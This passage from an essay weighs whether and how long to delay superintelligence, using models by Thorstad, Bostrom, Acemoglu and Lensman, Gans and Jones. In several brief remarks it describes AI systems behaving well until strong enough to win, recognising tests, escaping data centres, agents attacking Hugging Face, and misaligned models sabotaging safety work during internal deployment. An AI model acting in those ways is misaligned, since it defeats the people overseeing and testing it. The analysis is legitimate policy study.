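In this calculation, the value of halving the risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half the value of a century. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also shortens the future being saved by the same factor.

If the risk is 20% in every century and a century of human existence has value v, taking one percentage point off this century's risk is worth 0.01 × 5v, or five years of human existence. That is far less than Bostrom's ten million years. His figure comes from taking a percentage point off the total risk over all time, which is far harder. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, identifies three such errors and argues that correcting them puts the value of reducing existential risk well below the leading estimates.

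Relaxing the assumptions one at a time doesn't help much. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting a 20% risk by 10% is worth half of this century's value instead of a tenth. If each century is worth the same but people could somehow cut the risk by 10% in this and every future century, the gain would still be only five-ninths of a century's value.

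The result changes completely if this century is unusually dangerous. Suppose the risk is r during a single dangerous transition and falls to a much lower level s in every later century. Cutting the present risk by a fraction f still raises the chance of survival by fr, but survival is now worth v/s. The gain becomes

f × r × v/s.

If the risk is 10% this century and 0.1% in each later century, halving the present risk is worth 50 centuries, a hundred times as much as if the risk stayed at 10%. In this case, a higher present risk makes reducing it more valuable, as most people would expect.

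Thorstad discusses this possibility as the *time of perils*, an idea he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. He shows that the period must be short, as well as exceptionally dangerous, for reducing risk now to be very valuable. If the risk is 20% per century during the period and 0.1% afterwards, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries if the period lasts two centuries, but less than half a century if it lasts twenty. He compares this with a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending a great deal to survive makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

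He also doubts that risk will fall so far. Existential risk has risen because technology has become more powerful, and technology will presumably keep becoming more powerful. Growing wisdom might help, but he finds no detailed account of how it would cut risk by a factor of hundreds. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system that steers asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it. Settling other planets would protect people from volcanoes and asteroids, but hardly from a superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth.

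However, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that matters most here, which is that AI itself could end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He mentions this argument in a footnote but says it raises too many questions to answer in one article. If humanity faces the danger of building superintelligence only once, and a safe superintelligence would then help prevent other disasters, the formula for a single transition is the right one. If each new generation of AI brings a fresh chance of losing control, the constant-risk formula is closer to the truth. A single entity that controlled civilisation would also have the power to lock in bad values, which might itself be a catastrophe.

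Assuming that the risk stays constant also has implausible consequences. A commenter on the forum version of Thorstad's argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, pointed out that even a risk of 0.01% per century leaves practically no chance of surviving for ten billion years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to put the chance of humanity lasting a billion years either very high or very low.

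This uncertainty greatly affects the calculation. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 1% chance that risk will fall to one in a million per century after the transition. If it does, halving a 10% risk now would be worth 50,000 centuries, so the 1% chance alone adds 500 centuries to the average. Safety therefore still has a very high value, but this result relies on an unlikely case with a huge benefit, and anyone who worries about fanaticism will trust it less.

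Even on the plain result, fv, halving this century's risk would be worth half the value of everything people will experience in that time. Thorstad also accepts that some safety work may be worth paying for just because it benefits people alive today. His objection therefore removes the case for waiting millions of years, but a delay of a few years could still be worthwhile.

### Keeping options open

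In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that waiting can be valuable even for someone who doesn't mind risk and doesn't care about the distant future. They studied choices such as whether to develop a natural area. People who preserve the area this year can still develop it next year, but they can't undo development. If they expect to learn more about what the area is worth, being able to decide later has a value of its own, which economists call *option value*.

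An example shows when waiting is better. Suppose a company can deploy a new technology in either of two periods, and there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. Each period of use brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 30 if it is dangerous. The average result per period is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or +2, so deploying looks worthwhile. If "information arrives", everyone learns after the first period whether the technology is dangerous, even if nobody has deployed it.

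| | Deploy now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, no information | 4 | 2 |
| Reversible, information arrives | 10 | 8 |
| Irreversible, no information | 4 | 2 |
| Irreversible, information arrives | 4 | 8 |

Waiting is better only in the last row, where deployment cannot be undone and the company will learn whether the technology is safe before the second period. A company that deploys at once is stuck with the technology in both periods, for an average total of 4. A company that waits gives up the first period and deploys in the second only if the technology is safe, for an average total of 0.8 × 10, or 8. If deployment is reversible, the company can start now and stop if there is bad news. If no information is coming, a company that waits loses a period's benefits and faces the same choice later.

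In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend this idea to a whole economy. In their model, each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The damage is proportional to how powerful the technology has become, and some of the sectors that have adopted it by then can't switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

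Their worked example starts with a 20% chance of disaster, which is double a survey estimate of existential risk because they wanted to include lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each sector that uses the new technology has an even chance of being unable to switch back, and the damage each year is between one and five times what a sector produces. By Bayes' rule, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

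A sector should switch when its immediate gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. The sectors with the least potential for damage therefore go first, and adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up later. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, the best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and in almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

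A more promising technology can deserve a slower rollout. When the technology improves faster, the possible damage also grows faster, and more of the benefits lie in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. This holds only if the damage would be large. In sectors where a disaster would do less damage than the technology is worth, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private companies adopt too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage they might cause.

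Their model covers ordinary use of a technology in the economy, and the economy survives the disaster it considers. Extinction would be worse than any loss of output they consider, which strengthens the case for caution. But their results depend on the assumption that information arrives over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. They say this is a simplification, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

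### Learning by doing

The economist Joshua Gans objects that people may have to use AI to find out what is wrong with it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), the chance of discovering a harm rises with the share of the economy that uses AI. If people can reverse adoption, this is a reason to adopt faster. If they can't, those who would have adopted AI everywhere should hold back somewhat, while those who would have refused it may do better to try a little.

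This assumption changes the last row of the table a good deal. Waiting now brings no information and is worth only 2, so deploying everywhere at once, which is worth 4, is better than waiting. The best choice is a partial rollout. If the chance of discovering the danger equals the share of the economy that uses the technology, the company should deploy to two-thirds of the economy, which is worth about 4.7.

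Gans mostly considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and notes that fears of catastrophe mainly concern a more general kind of AI. In his model, a limited rollout can do only limited damage. But a superintelligence that escaped from one data centre might do unlimited damage, and people might discover the danger too late to respond. Information about such systems therefore has to come from safer sources, such as experiments on weaker models or tests in isolation. This information is harder to trust, because a model may recognise a test and a weaker model may behave differently from a stronger one.

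Waiting can also close options. People who die of a disease during the delay can't be saved by a later cure, and a country that falls behind may not catch up. In the last row of the original table, waiting is better by 4, so any irreversible loss from waiting that is greater than 4 makes it the worse choice. Because doing nothing doesn't automatically keep the most options open, option value is a reason to compare what each choice would make permanent.

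### When the first serious error is final

Trial and error fails if an early mistake can kill everyone, because nobody would be left to correct it. MIRI makes a version of this argument about a first critical try, and Hawking makes one about succeeding at the first attempt.

Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives an example from the history of nuclear weapons. In 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers expected. The designers had believed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, would be inert, but it turned into extra fuel. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. Eight years earlier, physicists had investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and end almost all life on Earth, and had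 correctly calculated that it wouldn't.

Humanity survived the physicists' mistake about lithium, but it wouldn't have survived a mistake about nitrogen. Excellent physicists worked on both problems, so skill alone couldn't guarantee that any mistake would be survivable. Bostrom makes a related point about low risk estimates. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis is seriously flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is, the real chance is at least one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times higher. When the estimated risk is very low, most of the danger can come from the possibility that the experts are wrong.

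People can't prove in advance that a new technology is safe, but they have usually coped through trial and error. A critic could therefore say that requiring such proof would have ruled out most of modern science. Nielsen mentions asbestos, DDT, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, all of which people eventually recognised as harmful, though only after millions had suffered. Trial and error worked in these cases because the damage built up slowly and left plenty of people able to respond.

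AI developers may learn enough from smaller, recoverable failures, such as the Hugging Face incident, to avoid a fatal one if dangerous behaviour grows gradually as models become more capable. But if a system behaves well until it is strong enough to win, as MIRI fears, developers will draw the wrong conclusions from those smaller failures.

This argument favours small steps as well as slow ones. A company that waited ten years and then built a system far beyond anything it had tested might create more danger than one that made ten smaller advances in the same period and checked the results each time. Going slowly matters because checks and repairs take time.

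Nielsen thinks speed itself could also be dangerous, because a superintelligence might discover new threats, including cheap ways to cause mass destruction, ten or a hundred times faster than people have. Societies often defend themselves through laws, institutions and infrastructure, which change slowly. For example, the United States took a long time to build up its fire safety measures, such as safer materials, alarms and building standards, on which it was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014. The gap between discovering a threat and defending against it could therefore widen even if the AI did exactly what its users asked. AI might help with defence as well, and Nielsen wants researchers to work on that, but he sees no guarantee that defence will keep pace.

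### Duty under ignorance

The arguments so far weigh outcomes against each other, but the philosopher Hans Jonas thought some bets are wrong whatever their expected outcome. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that people's power to affect the distant future through modern technology far exceeds their ability to predict the effects. He concluded that people must act so that genuine human life can continue. In his view, a person may risk their own life for a great prize, but nobody may risk the existence of humanity. When a technology could have effects on that scale, Jonas wanted decision-makers to give predictions of disaster more weight than predictions of great benefit.

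Thorstad's formula doesn't affect this argument, because the duty doesn't depend on how many centuries would follow. The objection that estimates of AI risk are unreliable doesn't weaken it either, since one of its premises is that we don't know the odds. Its other premises are that the duty exists and that it takes priority over the benefits people would give up. Someone who thinks that only people's welfare matters can reject both of these.

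Jonas's rule is too strict if any chance of extinction is enough to forbid an action. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this problem for precautionary principles in general. A strong precautionary principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. A new medicine might cause serious harm, but banning it might too, so the principle forbids both selling it and banning it. Building a superintelligence might cause extinction, but so might holding back, if humanity then died in a pandemic that a superintelligence would have prevented. A principle that forbids every option offers no guidance, and Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the dangers.

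Sunstein still accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. When people can't assign probabilities to a catastrophic danger, he thinks it can make sense to avoid the worst case, as long as they consider the cost of doing so and the new dangers it creates.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave a more exact account in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He recommends maximin, but only under conditions that he adapts from John Rawls:

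- decision-makers have no reliable probabilities
- they care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees
- the other options have outcomes that they can't accept

He adds that the threats must be realistic, which excludes the stranger who asks for your wallet.

Superintelligence meets some of these conditions better than others. The probabilities are unreliable, and human extinction is unacceptable to nearly everyone. But while a healthy person in a rich country might care little about the gains from superintelligence, those gains might be all that matters to someone with a fatal disease. The cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, and slower development doesn't if a less careful company may build the same system anyway or another catastrophe may come first. In that case extinction is the worst outcome of both options,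 and Gardiner's principle gives no reason to prefer either.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel tries to avoid Sunstein's problem by holding the precaution to the same standard of evidence as the danger. If a plausible account of how AI could kill everyone is enough to justify a slowdown, a plausible account of how the slowdown could lead to catastrophe is enough to rule it out. Among the precautions that pass this test, Steel favours those with smaller drawbacks.

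A good test for a proposal to slow AI is whether the proposal itself could plausibly lead to catastrophe. Stricter testing before release would probably pass, because it is hard to see how it could lead to extinction. A halt by the most careful company alone might fail, because a reckless rival could plausibly take the lead and cause a catastrophe. Supporters of the halt can't dismiss that risk as speculative while relying on equally speculative routes from AI to extinction. Nor can opponents demand proof of the danger from AI while treating the danger from a rival as obvious.

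### What a delay has to achieve

All four arguments work only if the delay lowers the risk or improves people's knowledge in time to act on it. If people spend five extra years on nothing useful, f is zero in Thorstad's formula, and so is the gain. The company in the table just loses a period's benefits if it waits without learning anything. A first attempt that would be fatal now would be just as fatal after five wasted years, and a delay that protects nobody doesn't fulfil a duty to protect humanity.

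If a delay raises the risk, the arguments about irreversibility favour speed. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% at the present pace. A delay might lower it to 8% by allowing more safety research, or raise it to 12% by handing the lead to a careless developer. The loss is just as large and permanent in both cases, so irreversibility makes it more important to identify the safer pace but doesn't by itself show which pace that is.

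Better knowledge also has to reach people who can use it. Researchers might discover a flaw in a model's training and fail to persuade the company to fix it. Some of the most useful research might also require systems that a slowdown keeps anyone from building. A delay is therefore most useful when people know what they need to find out and have a safe way to do so. Postponing the Castle Bravo test for ten years would have made no difference if its designers had still believed that lithium-7 was inert. They needed someone to check how it behaved inside the bomb, and time to change the design.

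## How long would it be worth waiting?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and these deaths will continue while people wait for superintelligence to become safer, some of them from diseases it might have cured. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to work out how long a wait is justified despite these deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, to which others have compared it. The patient may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation.

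But surgery risks one patient's life, whereas a failed launch could kill everyone and prevent all later generations. Bostrom deliberately leaves this difference out. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves the impersonal view for later work. In "Astronomical Waste", he counted all possible future lives and concluded that a small gain in safety was worth millions of years of delay. Most of the waits in the new paper are shorter than twenty years, mainly because he counts far fewer people.

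### Now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he assumes the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

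If the launch kills everyone at once with probability x, the average person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years. This is better than 40 years if

x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and nobody has shown that medicine could achieve anything like that. Bostrom also tries a much smaller gain, in which success gives people 60 more years instead of 40. The launch then raises life expectancy only if

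x < 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

If life after a successful launch were also twice as good as life now, the two thresholds would rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

Bostrom's tables label figures such as a 97% risk of extinction "acceptable AI-risk", but these figures apply only to someone who cares only about life expectancy and has no third option. He told one reader that the model isn't meant to show that such a risk is acceptable, and he warns in the paper that its analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Even for the person in the model, waiting for a safer launch may be much better than launching now.

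### When waiting makes the launch safer

In the next model, people can choose the launch date. Safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk every year, and each person has a 2.5% chance of dying per year, which gives them 40 more years of life on average. The table lists some of the optimal waiting times from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and its columns show how risky a launch would be today.

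| Share of risk removed each year | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait | never launch |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

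Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If researchers remove 90% of the risk each year, a 50% risk falls to 5% after one year and 0.5% after two, so further waiting soon gains little. If they remove only 1% each year, a 50% risk is still 45% after a decade, and by then more than a fifth of the people in the model have died. The longest waits are justified at intermediate rates, when progress is fast enough to make waiting worthwhile but too slow to remove most of the risk quickly.

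An early launch is therefore a bad sign when the reason for it is slow safety progress. In the first row, someone facing an 80% chance of extinction launches at once because safety will never improve and a 20% chance of 1,400 years of life is worth more to them than 40 years. Anyone who cares about humanity's survival would consider that a terrible choice.

### Whose loss counts?

A simplified model illustrates why people can agree on the danger of superintelligence but disagree about when to launch it. Suppose people care only about reaching a successful launch alive, so life before the launch has no value of its own. Let m be the background hazard, the yearly risk of death or catastrophe before superintelligence is in use. Let p be the risk of launching now, and suppose it falls at a rate r per year.

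Waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk at a rate of r × p. It also exposes people to the background hazard, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is m × (1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile until the two are equal:

rp = m(1 − p), which gives p = m/(m + r).

In an appendix, Bostrom derives the same rule for the case where life after the launch is infinitely good, except that he adds any discount rate to m.

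Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and halves every two years, so that r is about 0.35. For a person with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying, the best time to launch is after about 3 years, when the remaining risk is 6.7%. Someone who cares about humanity as a whole would instead use the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, because humanity survives the deaths of individuals. If that chance is 0.1%, the best time to launch is after about 12 years, when the remaining risk is 0.3%.

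| Chance of reaching a successful launch | Launch now | Wait 3 years | Wait 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average living person (m = 2.5%) | 80% | 86% | 74% |
| Humanity (m = 0.1%) | 80% | 93% | 98% |

Waiting twelve years instead of three makes humanity safer but leaves the average living person worse off. At present death rates, about 560 million people would die during the extra nine years. Better forecasts of AI risk can't settle which row to use, because the rows measure different losses. In both rows, though, waiting three years is better than launching immediately.

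The 2.5% hazard also overstates the harm of short delays. About 0.75% of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 62 million, die each year. Bostrom's constant hazard gives a reasonable average lifespan, but it assumes the same risk of death every year, while most people have a low risk for decades and a high one in old age. With a hazard of 0.75%, the three-year wait in the illustration becomes about six and a half years.

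The same change has a larger effect on Bostrom's own results. In his formula, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk equals (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months when m₀ is 2.5%, but about eleven years when it is 0.75%. The true wait would be a little shorter than eleven years, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. So even on a strictly person-affecting view, a moderate risk could justify a much longer delay than his table suggests.

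### Binder's and Jones's models

Binder (2021) had already studied the choice from humanity's side in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. A superintelligence could defend people against bioweapons, nuclear weapons and other AI systems, so each year without one carries some risk of a different catastrophe. Binder weighs this accumulating risk against the one-time risk of launching. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard rate. If safety means the chance that a launch succeeds, 1 − p, this is the same rule as in the illustration.

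Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Under the formula, this can happen even when other dangers are small. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year and safety work removes about 3% of the launch risk each year, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk is roughly 3%. If safety work were faster, the same hazard would justify waiting for a much safer system.

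Binder warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks. For example, a technique that cut the launch risk from 50% to 5% might persuade a selfish developer to launch instead of waiting. The developer's prospects would improve, but humanity would face a 5% risk sooner than it needed to.

*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* offers a simpler rule: delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and to raise it if not. This is a reasonable first guess, but it leaves out how quickly the AI risk is falling. If the AI risk is 20% and would still be 20% after a temporary delay, there is no reason to delay, however small the other risks are.

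In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks instead how long to keep using AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction in every year of use. In his model, a planner chooses the length of time that maximizes total well-being. Bostrom reports that the answer depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer, and that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also lowers mortality.

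Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and brings a 1% yearly chance of extinction. Another year of AI is then worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Suppose that ratio is six today. As people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them but staying alive matters just as much, so the ratio rises.

If every doubling of consumption brings the same benefit, the ratio takes 40 years to reach ten. By then people consume about 55 times as much as at the start, and the total chance of extinction is about a third. If each doubling instead brings half the benefit of the one before, the ratio reaches ten in under five years, and the total chance of extinction is only about 4%. With a 2% yearly risk, the limit would be five instead of ten, so it would be best not to use AI at all.

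Because the risk in Jones's model never falls, waiting has no safety benefit, and the planner chooses when to stop instead of when to start. Still, the comparison helps explain Bostrom's results. Greater wealth alone may justify only a small gamble for people who are already comfortable, but centuries of extra life can justify a large one. Much of the case for speed therefore depends on what superintelligence would do for medicine.

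Faster growth might also make people safer in the long run. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 paper that it could shorten the time of perils, even if it raised the danger at first, because richer societies can spend more on protection. This argument holds for AI only if the extra money buys protection before the dangerous system arrives.

### Discounting, better lives and aversion to risk

Bostrom also tests what happens if people care less about the distant future, expect life after the launch to be better, or dislike gambling with their lives. The table gives the best waiting time when safety work removes 10% of the risk each year.

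| What people care about | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Also discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discount, and life after launch is twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Discount, and life after launch is ten times as good | no wait | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |
| Discount, twice as good, and extra years lose value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

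Discounting lengthens the best wait because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today, so there is less reason to hurry. The effect is greatest when safety improves slowly. If the launch risk is 80% and falls by 1% a year, discounting extends the best wait from 14 years to 76.

The more life would improve after the launch, the shorter the best wait, because each year of delay postpones something more valuable. If the improvement is large enough, discounting the future becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the improvement sooner. But no improvement is large enough to make an immediate launch best in every case. When the improvement is very large, people mainly want to live to see it, and that can mean waiting for a safer launch.

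The last row takes into account that ten extra years mean more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would live for 1,390. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from research in health economics. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss between dying at once and doubling their remaining life, and his formula gives the same result. But without discounting, it also implies that someone with 40 years left would accept the toss if winning brought more than about 102 years. Many people would surely still refuse, so the formula may understate how cautious they are.

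The best launch date can also come while the risk is still very high. In the last row, someone who starts with a risk of 20% or more should launch when the risk has fallen to between 18% and 22%. If researchers could halve the risk every year, that person would wait until it was about 4%. Faster safety research therefore makes launching on the best date much safer, and if the starting risk is 50% or more, it also brings that date forward by several years.

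### Priority for the worst off

The best launch date differs from person to person. A healthy thirty-year-old in a rich country can wait ten years at little personal risk, but someone with terminal cancer can't. People who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom concludes that the best launch date is earlier if society gives extra weight to its worst-off members, as prioritarians think it should, but he gives no figures for how much earlier.

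The conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. If the badly off are those with few years left, priority goes to the old and the sick, who would benefit from speed. But some people think that anyone who reaches about seventy has had a full life, so the young have the most to lose. On that view the best wait is much longer, because an early launch could kill children before they have had a full life.

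Bostrom rejects this view, since old age seems unattractive largely because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend them. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but he expects it to roughly cancel out, since the young also want their parents and grandparents to live.

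### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly until they can build AGI, then be ready to slow down before deploying it at full scale. He reasons that researchers can learn only a limited amount from weaker systems. Once they have AGI, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the safety work. He expects this to bring rapid progress that soon slows.

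In one of his scenarios, AGI is available immediately, and safety work reduces risk at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. A 20% risk would fall to about 14% in under four months and to about 10% a year later, but would still be around 8% after another five years. The best pause is 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more.

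These pauses end exactly when Bostrom assumes that safety progress slows down. The model therefore shows that people should pause for as long as safety work is going well, but it provides no evidence that the work would go well for 1.3 years.

Bostrom finds that if people could also speed up the arrival of AGI, they often should. If AGI is five years away and launching now would carry a 20% risk, the best plan is to get AGI at once and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. But this assumes that rushing doesn't make the system harder to understand, and that all the danger comes at launch. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. If a superintelligence could escape that way, studying it before launch would also be dangerous, and rushing to build one would be much less attractive.

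Someone must also be able to pause at the right time. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is a few months ahead at most, which could be shorter than the pause his model calls for.

He then adds safety tests, so that people can launch early after good results and keep waiting after bad ones. In the scenario with AGI available immediately, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a similar scenario with faster progress in the later years, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing helps only modestly because the tests are weak. A system with a 20% chance of causing extinction passes each one 80% of the time. Real tests could be stronger, or weaker if the system recognises them and behaves well until it is deployed.

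### How a pause could backfire

All of these models assume that people can choose the launch date. Bostrom says nobody has that control, and lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. If nobody heeded a call for a pause and no disaster followed, the public might ignore the next warning. Badly designed rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork while the real danger continued.

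The work might also move to secret programmes, less careful countries or the military. Even if everyone obeyed a pause, chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime. AI might then advance suddenly when the pause ended, and society would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between.

Finally, a pause might never end. The people in charge of it probably wouldn't be very old or ill, so they and their successors would have personal reasons to prefer waiting. Bostrom worries that humanity could permanently lose the benefits of superintelligence, or that the system for enforcing the pause could lead to a totalitarian state.

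He assigns no probabilities to the items on this list, and he admits that campaigns for a pause could also do good, for instance by bringing more money to safety research. Some items are weaker than others. One reader of the paper granted that a pause in 2023 might have come too early but thought a pause in 2026 was unlikely to. The list is a better argument for choosing the form and timing of a pause carefully than for ruling one out. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up.

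### Criticisms and replies

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to restricting the analysis to people now alive. He cares about future generations, so the analysis leaves out one of his strongest preferences. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. He thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he is shocked that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

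The surgery comparison makes this omission stand out, because surgeons normally ask the patient first. Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, made a similar point in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the risks, and that his paper leaves open who should decide. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't help people who would refuse the operation, since a launch would put their lives at risk too.

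Häggström and Kulveit expect readers to take away a bolder message than Bostrom formally defends. If challenged, he can say that he only worked out what a person-affecting view implies, while others quote the surgery comparison as a case for racing ahead. Bostrom conceded to Kulveit that this was plausible. He added that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics and so worth studying separately.

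Another commenter thought it too implausible even for that, arguing that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments already care far more about their present citizens than about people who may live in the distant future. The commenter pointed to policies on climate and nuclear waste as signs that governments do care about later generations, and argued that giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

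To test how much this matters, one reader reprogrammed the model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait grew from eight months to eleven years, and people could still expect to live 1,008 years instead of 1,120. With this change, the best wait was at least four years in every case in Bostrom's table.

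Life expectancy hardly changes near the best launch date, so a long delay requires only a modest sacrifice. In the same example, launching at once gives an average of 1,120 years, and waiting eight months adds less than a year. Waiting five years takes about 27 years off an average of roughly 1,121, but the risk at launch falls from nearly 19% to 12%. Someone who gives even a little weight to future generations therefore has reason to wait well beyond the date best for people now alive.

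In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the share of people who die. Another reader objected that the model then treats a 20% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 20% of humanity, as long as the survivors get the same long lives. Most people would call the second option mass murder, but the first is worse in one respect, because it might leave nobody to continue the species. Bostrom replied that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. This could explain why the certain deaths seem worse to them, but it doesn't make the gamble acceptable.

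The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. One commenter pointed out that a few powerful people might control a superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that is a real possibility, "success" is worth less than 1,400 good years, and some of the danger remains even if nobody dies at the launch.

Several readers objected that people who are going to die have other hopes besides superintelligence. Medicine might slow ageing without it, and cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains for possible revival, might preserve some people until a safer launch. Bostrom doubts that many people would choose cryonics, but he agrees that longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, launching AGI in 50 years might make sense, since most people now alive could expect to see it.

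He calculates a more extreme case in which mortality before the launch falls to the level he expects after it. If AGI is already available and people discount the future by only 1.5% a year, the best pause is about 5 years for a 20% risk, 15 years for a 50% risk and 34 years for an 80% risk. But he never estimates how likely such medical progress is, so in effect he leaves it out of his main tables. In his replies, he wrote that if people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, a much slower and more cautious pace would be better on the person-affecting view.

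## What should be slowed: research, training, release or everyday use?

Bostrom's models have a single launch date, but a real AI system reaches the world in stages, and people could slow down any of them. Each stage carries its own dangers:

- *Capability research*, the search for better methods, harms nobody directly, but it brings superintelligence closer for everyone who learns the results. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that someone could steal a company's new methods and misuse them even if the company never built a dangerous model itself.
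- *Training* produces the system along with whatever goals it has, so misalignment and secret loyalties both start here.
- *Internal deployment* could let a misaligned model escape, sabotage safety work or pass its goals on to its successor. It also gives a few people exclusive access to the strongest AI, which could help them seize power.
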